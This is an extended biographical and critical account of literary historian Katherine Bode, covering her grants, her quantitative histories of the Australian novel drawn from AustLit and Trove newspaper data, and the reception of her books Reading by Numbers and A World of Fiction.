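# Katherine Bode: career, books and writing on data and AI

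## Education, university posts and fellowships

Katherine Bode is an Australian literary historian who uses large datasets to study books, newspapers and their readers. Since about 2021, Bode has also written about artificial intelligence. The Australian National University's *Academics* page lists Bode as Professor of Literary and Textual Studies, a post in the university's School of Literature, Languages and Linguistics in Canberra.

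Anyone who counts novels in a database has to know how the records got there, who chose them and which books were left out. The same questions apply to the text used to train a large language model (LLM), the kind of machine-learning system behind today's chatbots, which learns to predict and generate language from very large amounts of text. Literary historians have some experience with these questions, and Bode's comes from hands-on work. In *Fiction in 19th-century Australian Newspapers on Trove*, Bode (2018) told a panel of historians that making useful data is "not a simple matter of sucking information out of Trove", the National Library of Australia's online collection, because a good deal of research has to happen before anyone can analyse anything.

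### Training as a close reader

Bode trained in close reading, the detailed interpretation of the language of a single text, which is still the core of what most English departments teach. Bode earned a Bachelor of Arts with first-class honours from James Cook University, in Queensland, in 2000, according to the first-person account in Research Data Australia's *Dr Katherine Bode*. The degree was in English literature, and James Cook University's *Dr Katherine Bode* adds that it came with eight prizes, including the University Medal. Bode then went to the University of Queensland for a PhD and completed the dissertation in 2005. Other biographies, including AustLit's *Katherine Bode*, give 2006, probably when the university conferred the degree.

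AustLit is the main bibliographic database of Australian literature, and Bode later used its records as data. AustLit's *In/visibility* (2006) is almost certainly the entry for the thesis, a 256-page study of fiction by Australian women, published between 1998 and 2002, that dwells on the bodies of male characters. The thesis became Bode's first monograph, *Damaged Men, Desiring Women*. The blurb on PWN's *Damaged Men, Desiring Women* page opens with the same sentence as the thesis abstract, then describes novels in which men's bodies are damaged or suffering and the plots keep returning to whether female characters can look at them. Bode argues that such scenes both confirm and challenge patriarchal ideas of masculinity, since each novel draws on popular discussion of feminism and of a "masculinity crisis", and the two often conflict. *'Unexpected effects'* (Bode, 2006) took up the same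 theme and compared the Australian version of that crisis with the American one.

The journal Australian Literary Studies published Bode's work both before and after she turned to quantitative research. Her articles there include the first critical essay on the novelist Wendy Scarfe, a discussion of "wounded men" in women's novels, and a study that uses AustLit records to count the Australian novels that men and women published from 1930 to 2006.

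### Sydney and the turn to counting

In 2007 Bode took up a postdoctoral fellowship in the English department at the University of Sydney. The Australian Research Council (ARC), the government body that awards competitive research grants, funded both the fellowship and the project she worked on there with three senior scholars of Australian literature, Gillian Whitlock, Robert Dixon and Leigh Dale. The project grant ran from 2007 to 2010 and was the first of Bode's two grants under the council's Discovery scheme.

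Bode explained the reasoning behind the project in an article from its second year, *Beyond the Colonial Present* (Bode, 2008). She starts by noting that critics of Australian literature had argued for three decades that the canon, the short list of admired works, was a product of politics and taste, and that no book stands outside its market and society. Yet they kept writing about a few books at a time, usually the same ones. Her example is a survey chapter by Delys Bird on fiction from 1970 to 1999. Bird names 107 authors, a large number for one chapter, but more than 2,500 Australian authors published novels in those years. The chapter therefore covers only about 4% of them, and it includes little genre fiction.

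Bode borrowed from Franco Moretti, the literary scholar who gave the name "distant reading" to the study of literature through patterns across many texts or records. Moretti argued that a literary field is a system, and that a critic who read every book in it one by one would still not see how the system worked. Bode agreed, but rejected his conclusion that counting should replace close reading, since only some parts of literary culture can be counted. She thought that using either method alone leaves a poorer picture, because a graph cannot interpret a novel and a sensitive reading of one novel cannot show how many others there were.

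The proposed compromise was "resourceful reading". A researcher studying the Australian novel in the 1930s, for example, would first count whatever the records allow: sales, genres, places of publication, authors' earnings, the number of women authors and reviewers' responses. These counts show trends and turning points. The researcher would then choose texts to read closely for their place in the pattern, not because critics admire them. One option is to read the fiction or criticism that appeared in a particular week of each year.

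This argument applies most strongly to critics who generalise about a whole period from a handful of novels. Bode conceded that it hardly applies to a critic who reads two books and claims to understand those two. An early result supported the argument. A simple count of titles from 1960 to 1979 showed a decline in Australian novels, though literary historians remembered the 1970s as the start of a boom. Bode made the full case from such counts in *Reading by Numbers*, the 2012 book that grew out of this work.

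Much of the method came from book history, the study of how texts are produced, circulated, read and preserved. Book historians had long used ledgers and lists that critics ignored. Bode cites the scholar Tim Dolin, who used the borrowing records of public libraries to find out what Australians read in the nineteenth century. He found that popular fiction and overseas novels were far more important than histories of the Australian novel had suggested. Bode also borrows the historian Robert Darnton's comparison of literary statistics to the first European maps of the Americas, which were roughly right about the coastline but unreliable about the land.

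In 2008 Bode was optimistic about working with unreliable datasets. Australia has plentiful records, partly thanks to colonial bureaucracy, so a researcher can check one dataset against another and get steadily closer to what happened. This works when the datasets have different gaps, but it doesn't help if they are all missing the same kinds of book, a problem the article does not address.

The grant paid mostly for data and for demonstrations of how to use it. AustLit lists five linked projects under the name Resourceful Reading: two by Whitlock, on late twentieth-century anthologies and on asylum seekers' narratives; one by Dixon, on Australian literature in translation; one by Dale, on newspaper reviews from 1930; and Bode's *Reading by Numbers*. A funding record in ARDC's *Discovery Projects*, for $665,675 from 2007, very probably belongs to this grant. The record lists no investigators,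 but it closely fits the grant in its stated purpose, which was to enrich the new electronic archives of Australian literature and apply them to old questions of literary history and value.

The project also produced Bode's first edited collection. *Resourceful Reading* (Bode and Dixon, 2009) contains essays on the state of the discipline, worked examples of empirical research and reports on large online projects, such as a Tasmanian subset of AustLit. Its notice in *Australian Book Review* described a "quiet revolution" in the humanities, but pointed out that this rested on decades of mostly unacknowledged work by people who had seen the possibilities long before desktop computers.

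### Tasmania and Canberra

Bode moved to Hobart in mid-2009 for a lectureship in English at the University of Tasmania. In 2011 Bode moved to the Australian National University (ANU) and headed its Digital Humanities Hub, later the Centre for Digital Humanities Research, until 2013. Digital humanities is research in literature, history and related fields that uses digital collections and computational methods.

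In 2014, Bode and Paul Longley Arthur, a fellow digital humanities scholar, published the edited volume *Advancing digital humanities*. In their introduction, *Collecting ourselves*, they observed that the term "digital humanities" had become influential only in the previous decade and that its users spent much of their energy on defining it. To get past the definitions, they collected examples of how the methods were affecting particular disciplines, beginning with a chapter on digitising Samuel Beckett's novel *Watt*. In the same year, James Cook University gave Bode an outstanding alumni award for early-career achievement.

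By then the second Discovery grant was under way. Titled "'To be continued…': Exploring the World of Novels in Colonial Periodicals", it ran from 2013 to 2016 and funded research on the fiction that nineteenth-century Australian newspapers printed, usually in instalments. According to Bode's 2018 talk, the grant made it possible to hire a bibliographer, Carol Hetherington, for three years. Software could pull candidate stories out of Trove, but each arrived with its title, author, chapter number and other details run together in a single heading. It took extensive manual work to separate these details into fields, trace stories that had appeared under several titles or names, and find out who the authors were and where they came from. The project found more than 21,000 novels, novellas and short stories, and became the basis of *A World of Fiction* (2018).

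In 2016 Bode moved to a continuing position in literature, in the school that still lists the post. AcademicJobs, a careers site, dates the promotion to full professor to 2020 without giving a source. The date is plausible, since Bode's own slides from July 2018 and a Berlin profile from late 2019 both have "Associate Professor". The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Our newly elected Fellows in 2020* (2020) names Bode among 22 new Fellows, for work in digital humanities, literary studies and book history. The academy describes election as the highest honour for achievement in the humanities in Australia.

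### "Reading at the Interface" and the visiting fellowships

Bode's largest single block of research time came from an ARC Future Fellowship, a salary award for mid-career researchers. Her fellowship project, "Reading at the Interface: Literatures, Cultures, Technologies", began in 2018 and was planned to run for five years, to 2022. Australian National University records show it finishing at the end of 2023.

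The earlier grants had dealt mainly with what authors wrote and publishers printed. This one dealt with reception, or how readers respond to books. According to the University of Virginia Library's summary, the project started from an old insight of cultural criticism that meaning arises when texts, contexts and readers interact, rather than being contained in the texts. If that is right, a dataset of texts alone lacks much of what a literary scholar wants to study. Bode planned to fill the gap with new and extensive digital evidence of reception. The project was also to build an interactive platform connecting academic work on Australian literature with public discussion of it.

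The university's project record lists three publications as outputs, but not the platform. "Doing (Computational) Literary Studies" is an article from 2023. Computational literary studies (CLS) uses statistics and algorithms to study literary texts or data about them, for example to estimate how the vocabulary of novels changed over a century. "Beyond Two Cultures", a 2025 chapter, presents CLS as a form of digital scholarly editing. "Computational literary studies and AI", also from 2025, is a handbook entry that Bode wrote with C. Bradley. Judging by their titles, all three are about method, whereas the proposal described a study of Australian readers. They show that AI entered the project as a question about computational methods in literary research.

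From October to December 2019, Bode was a senior fellow at Temporal Communities, a literary research cluster in Berlin, with a project on how human reading relates to computer modelling (*Katherine Bode (Australian National University)*, Temporal Communities). Bode was also a visiting research fellow in the digital humanities laboratory at King's College London. The laboratory's profile (*Katherine Bode*, King's Digital Lab) calls *A World of Fiction* Bode's most recent book and Bode an associate professor, so the profile must date from between 2018 and Bode's promotion.

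Another ARC grant extended the newspaper research into the twentieth century. GrantConnect's *Read all about it* lists its value as $290,606 and its aim as discovering, with the public's help, tens of thousands of unrecorded novels, novellas and short stories in newspapers of that period. The grant ran from October 2020 to September 2023, according to James Cook University's *Read all about it*. Neither record names Bode, but the connection is fairly safe because AcademicJobs credits Bode with a grant from the same ARC scheme, Special Research Initiatives, and the bibliography *Katherine Bode*, on a computing research index, lists a 2023 conference paper by Bode with almost the same title as the grant.

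## Reading by Numbers (2012): the Australian novel counted

The project that Bode began in Sydney led to *Reading by Numbers* (Bode, 2012), a history of the Australian novel that draws on AustLit's records and puts little emphasis on any single novel. Bode asked who wrote the novels, who published them and where, and whether they came out as books or in newspaper instalments. The answers contradict much of what literary historians had written, largely because they had ignored newspaper serials and pulp fiction.

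### What AustLit records

AustLit dates from 2000, when its founders merged several specialist databases and bibliographies. More than a hundred researchers from universities and the National Library of Australia then worked to fill its gaps. By 2012 it held bibliographical details for hundreds of thousands of works and authors. Bode worked from these details rather than from the text of the novels.

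Bode chose novels partly because AustLit covers them better than any other kind of fiction. But AustLit describes its coverage of westerns, romances and self-published books as "representative rather than full". It indexes more than a thousand periodicals, but that coverage is also incomplete. AustLit's staff decide case by case what counts as Australian, considering where an author was born and grew up and what the fiction is about. As a result, the database includes only some of the novels by Fergus Hume and B. L. Farjeon.

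Bode concentrated on two periods, 1830 to 1899 and 1945 to 2009, and sorted the novels by publisher, place and form of publication, and the author's gender. She counted only each novel's first publication, whether as a book, a serial or both, because AustLit's record of reprints was certain to have large gaps. She also dropped some entries, such as overseas novels that AustLit lists only because Australia once banned them.

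### From records to arguments

Bode begins by establishing who compiled a source, why and how, which the book historian Simon Eliot calls the source's biography. She admits that the money and labour behind the AustLit database came from a nationalist movement in Australian literary studies, whose version of history the book attacks.

Sorting comes next and takes more judgement than one might expect. The published dataset *Australian Novels, 1830 to 1899* has one label for novels whose book and serial versions appeared in the same year, and another for serials that became books many decades later. It has a third label for just one novel, because Bode could not work out whether the book came out before the serial or in the same year.

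The last step is modelling, an idea Bode takes from the digital humanities scholar Willard McCarty. A model in this sense is a simplified picture that a researcher builds in order to change it. For example, if a genre seems to have grown because the government funded certain publishers, the researcher removes those publishers from the data and redraws the graph. If the growth remains, the explanation was wrong. Bode built hundreds of these models and printed 24 graphs.

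Because the AustLit bibliography kept changing, Bode updated her data about every six months for four years. The updates added and removed titles, but the overall trends stayed the same. This is good evidence that routine corrections to AustLit don't account for the results, though the updates couldn't reveal a kind of novel that the bibliographers never looked for. Bode therefore offers the graphs as indications, not proof. Some critics had objected that counting does violence to individual books. Bode still answers that counting and close reading serve different purposes, and she adds that numbers, like language, give only imperfect access to the world.

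As in 2008, Bode accepts much of Moretti's case for counting. She agrees that a few admired books can't stand for the rest, and that reading the fiction of nineteenth-century Britain at a novel a day would take about a century. She calls her own work a form of distant reading. But she rejects Moretti's confidence in his data, a criticism she took further in 2017. He calls his graphs "snapshots" of the literary field, as if nobody had decided what to count. He also writes that data can show when Britain began to produce a new novel every week, day or even hour, although nobody has a complete list of British novels.

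Bode also objects to Moretti's search for general laws. He graphed the rise of the novel in five countries and proposed that people acquire a novel-reading habit when about one new title appears each week. But Nigerians were reading imported novels before Nigerian authors published many of their own, so the number of local titles is a poor guide to when the habit began.

### Newspapers before books

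British firms published 66% of the book editions of Australian novels between 1830 and 1859, and colonial firms published 21%. For books alone, then, the standard account of colonial fiction is roughly right about the early decades. In that account, authors sent their stories to London, Australian readers waited for the finished books to arrive by ship, and local publishing was a sideline for printers and booksellers.

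It fails for the decades after 1860, when about half of all Australian novels ran as serials. Most of these appeared first in colonial periodicals, and most were never published as books.

| | 1860s | 1870s | 1880s | 1890s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of novels that ran as serials | 52% | 46% | 51% | 17% |
| Share of book editions from colonial publishers | 17% | 34% | 37% | 21% |
| Share of book editions from British publishers | 64% | 50% | 49% | 64% |

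Of the Australian novels published from 1860 to 1889, whether as serials or books, 61% first appeared in the colonies. Local periodicals published 188 novels in those years, and British book publishers published 139. Among periodicals, the Australian Journal, a magazine, published the most novels, with 35, followed by the Sydney Mail, the weekly companion to a daily newspaper, with 33. Among book publishers, the London firm Sampson Low led with 15, and the leading colonial firm, George Robertson, published nine.

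Earlier historians dated the boom in serials to the mid-1870s and credited new technology, above all fast rotary presses. In Bode's data the rise begins in the early 1860s, so the presses can't have started it. Bode points instead to population growth, though the evidence for this is mostly that the timing fits. The number of non-Indigenous colonists grew from 405,356 in 1850 to 1,145,585 in 1860, after the discovery of gold, and newspapers in Sydney and Melbourne were soon competing for readers.

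The pattern reversed in the 1890s, when serials declined and the number of Australian novels published in Britain rose to 225, from 55 in the 1880s. Bode argues that British firms were moving into a market that colonial papers had already shown to exist. This is plausible, although the evidence for the market is indirect. The Melbourne *Age* sold about 80,000 copies a day in 1888, but nobody knows how many of its buyers read the novel serialised in it, and Bode calls the buyers only a potential readership.

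Bode also suspected, correctly, that the count of serials was too low, since old newspapers are easy to lose and slow to search. In *Beyond Britain and the Book* (2023), a chapter on the same period, Bode writes that "the vast majority" of Australian novels were serialised, well above the half that AustLit's records had suggested.

### The golden age of local publishing

Bode found that Australian firms published 73% of Australian novels in the 1950s and 69% in the 1960s, but that their share fell from 60% in the early 1970s to 36% in the late 1980s. This is almost the opposite of what historians of the twentieth century had described. They held that British firms still controlled the Australian market until about 1970, when government money and national feeling produced a supposed golden age of local publishing, which multinational companies ended in the 1990s.

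The explanation is pulp fiction, the cheap paperback westerns, war stories, crime novels and romances that newsagents sold. Two local firms, Cleveland and Horwitz, published 2,697 novels between 1945 and 1969. Angus & Robertson, which histories of the period describe as the dominant Australian publisher, published 148. Import restrictions kept American pulp out of the country from 1939 to 1959, and Australian firms filled the gap, often with westerns that read like American ones. Cleveland and Horwitz were still the two largest publishers of Australian novels in the 1970s.

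Without the larger pulp publishers, the data support the older account of British dominance. British firms then account for about 60% of Australian novels in the 1950s and 1960s, and local firms for 22% and later 15%. Whether Britain dominated therefore depends on whether pulp westerns, such as those Cleveland published, count as Australian novels. Bode thinks they have to, if the subject is what Australians wrote, published and bought. A defender of the golden age could fairly reply that the argument was not about pulp fiction.

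But the golden age looks modest even when pulp novels are excluded. Local firms' output of other novels rose from 98 in the early 1970s to 255 in the late 1980s, yet their share of the non-pulp total rose only from 19% to 25%. Over the same years, the multinationals, which were supposed to have ended the golden age, increased their share from 15% to 44%. This is the more damaging result for the received history because it doesn't depend on pulp.

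The trend in literary fiction is harder to measure because AustLit has no such category. Bode treated every novel without a genre label as literary, which is a crude test. The literary share, measured this way, rose slightly until the late 1970s and then declined gradually. Mark Davis, who used the same database, had found a much sharper drop, from 60 literary novels in 1996 to 32 in 2004. Bode found a fall of 22% over the same years. Davis had counted only the ten publishers with the highest sales, so his count is closer to what shops sold. Bode included every publisher, even authors who published themselves, which makes her count closer to what people wrote.

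Bode also reports a recovery in local publishing, from 32% of Australian novels in the 1990s to about 39% in the 2000s. She should have treated this recovery more cautiously, because most of it consists of books that authors paid to publish. Subsidy publishers, which charge authors a fee, produced 5% of the locally published novels in the 1990s and 17% in the 2000s. Without those titles, the local share rises only from about 30% to about 32%.

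### A worked example: men and women as novelists

Until the 1970s, literary historians generally assumed that colonial Australia had no women novelists worth mentioning. Feminist critics corrected this, but they tended to place the great age of women's writing in the early twentieth century. Maryanne Dever, for example, saw an "almost unprecedented concentration of women writers" between the wars. Connie Burns and Marygai McNamara thought that women wrote almost half the novels of the first half of the century.

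In Bode's count, women wrote 32% of Australian novels from 1855 to 1899 and men wrote 60%, with the author's gender unknown for the other 8%. From 1900 to 1939, women wrote 35% and men 63%, with 2% unknown. The increase in women's share is small and may not be real, because if every unknown author was a woman, the share fell from 40% to 37%. Bode thinks many of the unknown authors probably were women, because most of the anonymous and pseudonymous novels were serials, where women were overrepresented. Women's share had already reached 41% between 1855 and 1869, and it was only slightly higher, at 43%, in the 1910s, when the First World War affected the figures.

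Bode suggests that critics had missed this because they preferred the serious, realist novels of the 1930s to colonial romances, and because many of the colonial novels had been published only in newspapers.

In the nineteenth century, women's novels were more likely than men's to be serialised and less likely to become books. Yet until the 1890s women published more books in Britain than men did, although men wrote more novels overall. Men's books came out mostly in the colonies, where authors often had to pay part of the cost. Bode concludes that women were the more successful novelists by the standards of the time. In the 1890s British publishers took on many more colonial men, and women lost their lead in Britain.

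Moretti had noticed similar swings between men and women in British fiction, and argued that they helped the novel beat other literary forms by letting it draw on two pools of talent. Bode accepts that the swings happen but thinks Moretti's explanation accounts for very little, because it treats men's and women's writing as naturally different and leaves out their social context. She argues instead that the novel's status differed between Britain and the colonies. Victorian Britain regarded it as a rather low form that women wrote and read, so publishers were open to women. In the colonies, writing novels had value for men earlier, partly as a way to express a colonial identity. This would also explain why men wrote most Australian novels at a time when women wrote most British and American ones.

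The weak point is inferring success from the number of titles. A count of titles records that a book came out in London, but not how much anyone admired it. Bode's own chapter on publishing shows that nearly all the authors who published books in Britain before 1860 were living there, so a London publisher's name on a novel could simply mean that the author had gone home. This matters less after 1860, when about half of the authors who published overseas were still in the colonies.

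A count of titles also does not measure readership. About a third of the Australian novels that British firms published between the 1860s and the 1880s came out in several volumes, an expensive format meant for British subscription libraries, and many of these probably never reached Australia. The count treats a woman's three-volume novel published in London and a man's serial in the Sydney Mail as one novel each, although the woman may have had more prestige and far fewer Australian readers.

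According to Hoskins's summary in *Before You Read* (2014), men wrote most Australian novels from 1945 until the 1990s, when women overtook them. Feminist critics had linked women's liberation to the growth in women's writing from about 1970. Bode agrees that politics played a part but gives more weight to the market, because the change was strongest in genre fiction. Torstar, the owner of the romance publisher Mills & Boon, published 157 Australian novels in the 1970s and 294 in the 1980s.

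To measure prestige, Bode made a separate count of the twenty authors critics discussed most in each decade. She argues that men returned to the centre of critical attention in the 1990s and 2000s, just as women came to write most of the novels, and that the novel lost standing because women now dominated it. This last claim is less secure, since the novel could have lost standing for other reasons over the same years.

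### Reviews

Dever reviewed the book enthusiastically for *Australian Literary Studies*, even though Bode had disputed Dever's account of the interwar years. In *Review of Reading by Numbers*, Dever (2012) called it "as exciting as it is unsettling" and thought it could transform the field. She valued it as an assessment of digital methods as well as a history of the novel.

Hoskins also admired it, especially Bode's refusal to treat counting as a replacement for close reading, but had two complaints. One was the title. Readers who know Moretti's work might expect computer analysis of the language of thousands of novels, but Bode studied publishing records. Hoskins suggested that *Trends in Historical Publishing* would be more accurate. Hoskins has a point, because the evidence is much stronger on how novels reached the market than on how people read them, although Bode does say on the first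 page that the data come from a bibliography.

The other complaint was that Bode explains too little of her day-to-day method and leaves much of the detail to the endnotes. She had partly anticipated this by releasing her datasets for other researchers to check and re-sort, since a printed book has no room for hundreds of models. They can redraw any graph in the book and test a different explanation, but they can't see which explanations Bode tried and dropped.

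## A World of Fiction (2018): newspaper fiction and the making of a dataset

*Reading by Numbers* dealt with novels that bibliographers had already listed. For her next project, Bode had to find the stories herself in millions of scanned newspaper pages, and the work made her more critical of how other scholars used digital collections. She published this criticism before *A World of Fiction*, in the *Modern Language Quarterly* essay *The Equivalence of “Close” and “Distant” Reading* (Bode, 2017). The essay criticized the two best-known approaches to large-scale literary history: Moretti's distant reading and the "macroanalysis" of Matthew Jockers, who co-founded the Stanford Literary Lab and often worked with Moretti. She argued that both describe past literature in "limited, abstract, and often ahistorical ways".

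### The argument with Moretti and Jockers

Bode blames the neglect of textual scholarship, the work of bibliographers and editors who find out which versions of a text exist and how they differ. The essay became the first chapter of *A World of Fiction* (Bode, 2018), where she gives an example from Moretti's study of the titles of some 7,000 British novels. His graph of the number of novels stops at 1836, and he explains in a footnote that the bibliography he used for later years very probably "significantly overstates" the total. Yet his other graphs use the same bibliography and continue to 1850, so they include some novels that by his own account probably never existed.

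Jockers made bolder claims in *Macroanalysis* (2013), writing that digital libraries were close to comprehensive and were fast replacing the sample. He did not call his own collection of 3,346 nineteenth-century novels "incomplete, interrupted, haphazard" until the last chapter. Bode could find titles and authors for only 106 of them. Without the full list, nobody can tell which novels are missing or test a different explanation on the same data.

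She also objects that the two men usually sorted novels by the author's nationality and the date of first publication as a book. A reader in 1830 could choose from old books, foreign books and reprints as well as the year's new novels, and many stories never became books. The historian William St Clair found that five of the six male Romantic poets who now make up the canon had tiny readerships in the early nineteenth century. Bode considers counts of first editions a poor guide to what people were reading, but she accepts that they can answer questions about new writing, and names *Reading by Numbers* as an example of the approach.

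The "equivalence" in the essay's title is with the New Critics of the early and middle twentieth century, who made close reading their core method and looked for meaning in the text alone. Bode argues that distant readers also look for meaning in the text alone, but in thousands of texts at once. She cites work by Mary Elizabeth Leighton and Lisa Surridge on Wilkie Collins's *The Moonstone*. Critics debate what the novel meant to Victorian readers as if those readers had all read the same text, although the British and American serials differed markedly. Unlike distant readers, close readers at least cite a particular edition, and its editor has often explained where the text came from. In 2008 Bode had wanted to combine counting with close reading, but by 2017 she thought that no combination of methods would help if the data represented the past badly.

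The essay set off an argument on Twitter and on scholars' blogs. Laura McGrath followed it as a graduate student, and in her Post45 review, *Katherine Bode, A World of Fiction*, she recalls three objections: Moretti and Jockers do not represent distant reading, Bode writes librarians out, and the method won't scale. In McGrath's paraphrase, Bode answered that of course the two men were not representative, that she had not written librarians out, and that scale was not the point.

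The book makes the first two answers more convincing. Bode surveys several projects that she thinks are much better than Moretti's and Jockers's, and still finds gaps. Ed Finn, for example, carefully explained how he had collected book recommendations from Amazon, but he didn't publish the data, and that version of Amazon no longer exists. The Viral Texts project, led by Ryan Cordell and David Smith, traces passages that American newspapers reprinted from one another. The contents of its public database keep changing, and the project does not estimate what share of American newspapers its main source holds. So the critics were right about Bode's choice of targets, but her main complaint still holds. The book also has a whole chapter on how librarians' decisions shaped the data.

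The objection about scale is harder to dismiss. Bode's method needs a lot of checking by hand, and she says a dataset of this kind is not meant to cover all times and places. If other scholars followed her example, they would come to know a few literatures very well but would take a long time to reach the rest.

### How a newspaper story becomes data

The book began with the question of what fiction nineteenth-century Australian newspapers published. Newspapers were the colonies' main source of fiction, because books were expensive and local magazines rarely lasted. The scholar Elizabeth Morrison had estimated that about 80% of the stories came from overseas, but very little was known about these. In the late 1980s she checked the newspapers published in the colony of Victoria on or about 31 August 1889 and found 28 different novels running, but nobody could index a century of newspapers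 this way by hand.

Bode's search for newspaper fiction was possible because of Trove, for which the National Library and the state and territory libraries began digitising newspapers in 2007. When she stopped collecting on 16 July 2015, Trove had 17.6 million searchable pages, compared with 11.2 million in the British Newspaper Archive and 9.7 million in Chronicling America, the Library of Congress's collection. Price (2019), in *Review of A World of Fiction*, ranks Trove above comparable British, European and American efforts for both quality and thoroughness. A story can still be lost at several points, however.

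First, a library had to keep the paper. The libraries' own lists include as many as 374 New South Wales titles with no known copies or with long gaps. Even if the paper survived, the serial may not have, because libraries often didn't keep the supplements that came with many country papers. Outside agencies partly or wholly produced these supplements. Bode found that most provincial newspaper fiction appeared in them, so this is probably the most serious loss.

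Next, a library had to choose to digitise the newspaper. Bode compared Trove's holdings with trade directories from 1886, 1888 and 1892, and found that Trove had about 28% of the newspapers then published at least weekly. The figure was about 25% for the two largest colonies, New South Wales and Victoria, and 53% for the two smallest, Tasmania and Western Australia. Coverage was also lower for later years. Trove had every provincial New South Wales newspaper from 1850 but only 27% of those from 1890.

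Software then turned the page image into text. Trove divides each page into articles, and contractors correct the title and first few lines of each by hand, aiming for 99% accuracy. The rest of the text is much less reliable. If the software attached an instalment of the serial to the article above it, the instalment would appear under that article's title, and a search could miss the story.

To find the serials, Bode searched for words that newspapers used to introduce fiction, such as "storyteller" and "tales and sketches". Trove (2019) explains in a post on the project that searching for known authors and titles finds only the stories one expects and misses those that appeared anonymously or under a new title. Bode adds that it also brings up obituaries, book reviews and literary gossip. "Chapter" worked best, because it often appeared both in the heading and throughout the story, and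 Trove ranks such articles higher. "Part" was useless, because it brought up unrelated items such as "Part Calf, Part Horse!" Random checks suggested that the method found most of the fiction in the digitised papers.

Finally, Bode and Hetherington had to decide which results were fiction and who had written them. Searches for "chapter" also returned reports of lodge meetings. Newspapers serialised history and travel writing too, often with a narrator and some suspense, so they judged doubtful cases one by one. They recorded the author's name printed with each story separately from the name of its actual author, who was sometimes hard to identify. At first they took "Captain Lacie" for a pseudonym. Then they found an article, with a portrait, about the "celebrated Australian writer" of that name, and Bode published an article that treated him as real. Later a 1902 newspaper story turned up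 that identified Lacie as James J. Wright.

The result was 9,263 titles of what Bode calls extended fiction, from 258 newspapers. About 98% ran over two or more issues, and the rest had at least 10,000 words in a single issue. Because papers often reprinted one another's stories, the titles represent 6,015 different works. Bode set aside about 7,300 shorter stories, which she thought editors often chose just to fill a column.

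### A scholarly edition of a literary system

Bode's remedy comes from textual editing. An editor of *Hamlet* has to choose between early printings that disagree, and a scholarly edition presents the resulting text with the editor's sources and reasons. Bode proposes the same for a literary system, meaning the works that people published, circulated and read in a particular place and time. The dataset takes the place of the edited text. She calls research on this basis "data-rich literary history".

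Bode says such an editor has to assess how well the digital collection matches the period, examine how the collection describes its documents, explain how the data were extracted from it, and publish the data. The published version must stay fixed, because Trove keeps growing and the same search will give different results next year. Scholars who can't program should also be able to use it. Bode's dataset lists the sources for its attributions, so a reader can dispute the identity of one author without rebuilding the dataset. Russell (2018), in *The Edition*, took up the idea for WhatEvery1Says, a project on how the media discuss the humanities.

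Bode planned to offer the data both as a download from the University of Michigan Press and through a searchable database at the ANU. Nearly a year after the book came out, McGrath could not find the download on the publisher's site, though Bode assured her it was coming. McGrath got the data from the database instead and found the records "incredibly clean and straightforward". Bode admits in the book that the database may last only as long as she works at the university.

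Anyone can use the database, To Be Continued, to search and export the stories, correct the text or add fiction they have found in Trove. It includes the short stories and fiction from the early twentieth century, and has grown to more than 36,000 publications, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *To be continued*. To check the book's figures, users have to select the smaller "curated dataset" within it.

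### What the newspapers printed

Bode's chapter on authorship uses bibliometrics, the statistical analysis of publication records. Newspapers printed 36% of the titles with no author's name and about 12% under a pseudonym, and Bode could not establish who had written 38% of them. To avoid dropping these titles, she made two counts. The first covers only the authors she could identify. The second covers "inscribed" authorship, the gender or nationality a reader would have inferred from the printed name, the title or the opening lines. McGrath gives the example of George Eliot, who is a woman in the first count and a man in the second.

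Men wrote 65% of the titles by known authors, and 67% of the names that indicated a gender were male. Studies of British and American periodicals had generally found that women dominated. Bode concludes that colonial editors thought their readers preferred men's fiction, and points out that editors named the author of 69% of the titles by known men but only 57% of those by known women. This is reasonable evidence, but editors could only choose from what authors and agencies offered them, so some of the preference for men's fiction may have come from the sellers.

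Nationality varied with the kind of newspaper:

| Share of titles by known authors | All newspapers | Metropolitan | Provincial |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 51% | 63% | 42% |
| Australian | 24% | 23% | 26% |
| American | 21% | 12% | 28% |

British fiction is the most common in Bode's data, but editors were as willing to advertise a story's Australian origins as its British ones. Some foreign stories even acquired an Australian setting. For example, several newspapers reprinted "Florabel's Lover", by the American romance writer Laura Jean Libbey, as "The Rival Belles of Parramatta". Many recent critics had instead described colonial readers as interested almost entirely in British writing.

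Bode found about 5,200 fiction titles in provincial newspapers, which historians had thought rarely printed fiction, and 3,800 in metropolitan ones. From the late 1870s the provincial papers also became the main outlet for Australian men's fiction, while women wrote about half of the Australian fiction in the metropolitan papers of the early 1880s. In *Reading by Numbers* Bode had treated women as the more successful colonial novelists because they published more books in London. The newspaper evidence complicates this view, since the metropolitan papers seem to have given Australian fiction less prominence once women wrote more of it.

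Bode used network analysis, which maps the links between things, to study newspapers that had printed the same stories. Half of the fiction titles appear more than once. But she distrusts the diagrams that usually come with the method. The software places each newspaper according to its links with the others, so adding the missing papers could rearrange the whole diagram. With about three quarters of the newspapers missing, a diagram would show what she calls a "fictitious" system, so she relied on counts instead.

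The results, which first appeared in *Fictional Systems* (2017), change the history of syndication, the sale of one story to many newspapers. Bode found that Tillotson's Fiction Bureau, the British agency on which earlier studies concentrated, was one of many suppliers and became systematically involved with colonial papers a decade earlier than historians had thought. Cameron, Laing and Co., a local agency that historians had overlooked, published more Australian fiction in the nineteenth century than anyone else, including book publishers. This ranking is provisional, because papers missing from Trove could add to rival agencies' totals as well as to Cameron, Laing and Co.'s.

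Bode combined two machine-learning methods to see whether Australian fiction was distinctive. Topic modelling finds groups of words that tend to occur together, such as "creek sheep cattle horses". Decision trees then sort the stories by how prominent each group is. According to Whiki's *Bode 2018*, a page of reading notes on the book, the main result was that word patterns indicated an author's nationality more strongly than their gender.

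Australian stories stood out for their rural settings and for the number of Aboriginal characters, whom earlier critics believed colonial fiction had left out. The portrayals relied on negative stereotypes, and Bode argues that they helped to assert the colonists' ownership of the land. Stories of bush life were also common well before the 1890s, when critics usually say the tradition began. The sorting by itself is weak evidence of a national tradition, since a story set on a sheep station will mention sheep wherever its author came from. A subtler difference was that British fiction dwelt on how the past shapes the present, while American fiction was more optimistic about the future. Fiction by Australian women and fiction in city papers were closer to the British pattern, while fiction by Australian men and fiction in country papers were closer to the American one.

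### Can statistics repair a collection?

Ryan Cordell, whose project Bode had criticised, thought the book should become a standard reference for courses on humanities data. He praised it for combining computational analysis with the making of editions, which digital scholars usually keep apart. He was less convinced by Bode's claim that literary historians deal with what happened, not what probably happened. McGrath, by then associate director of the Stanford Literary Lab, called the book "a major achievement". Her main frustration was that Bode kept returning to Moretti and Jockers, which she thought did a disservice to a strong argument. That seems right, since Bode's own survey of the field shows there were better opponents.

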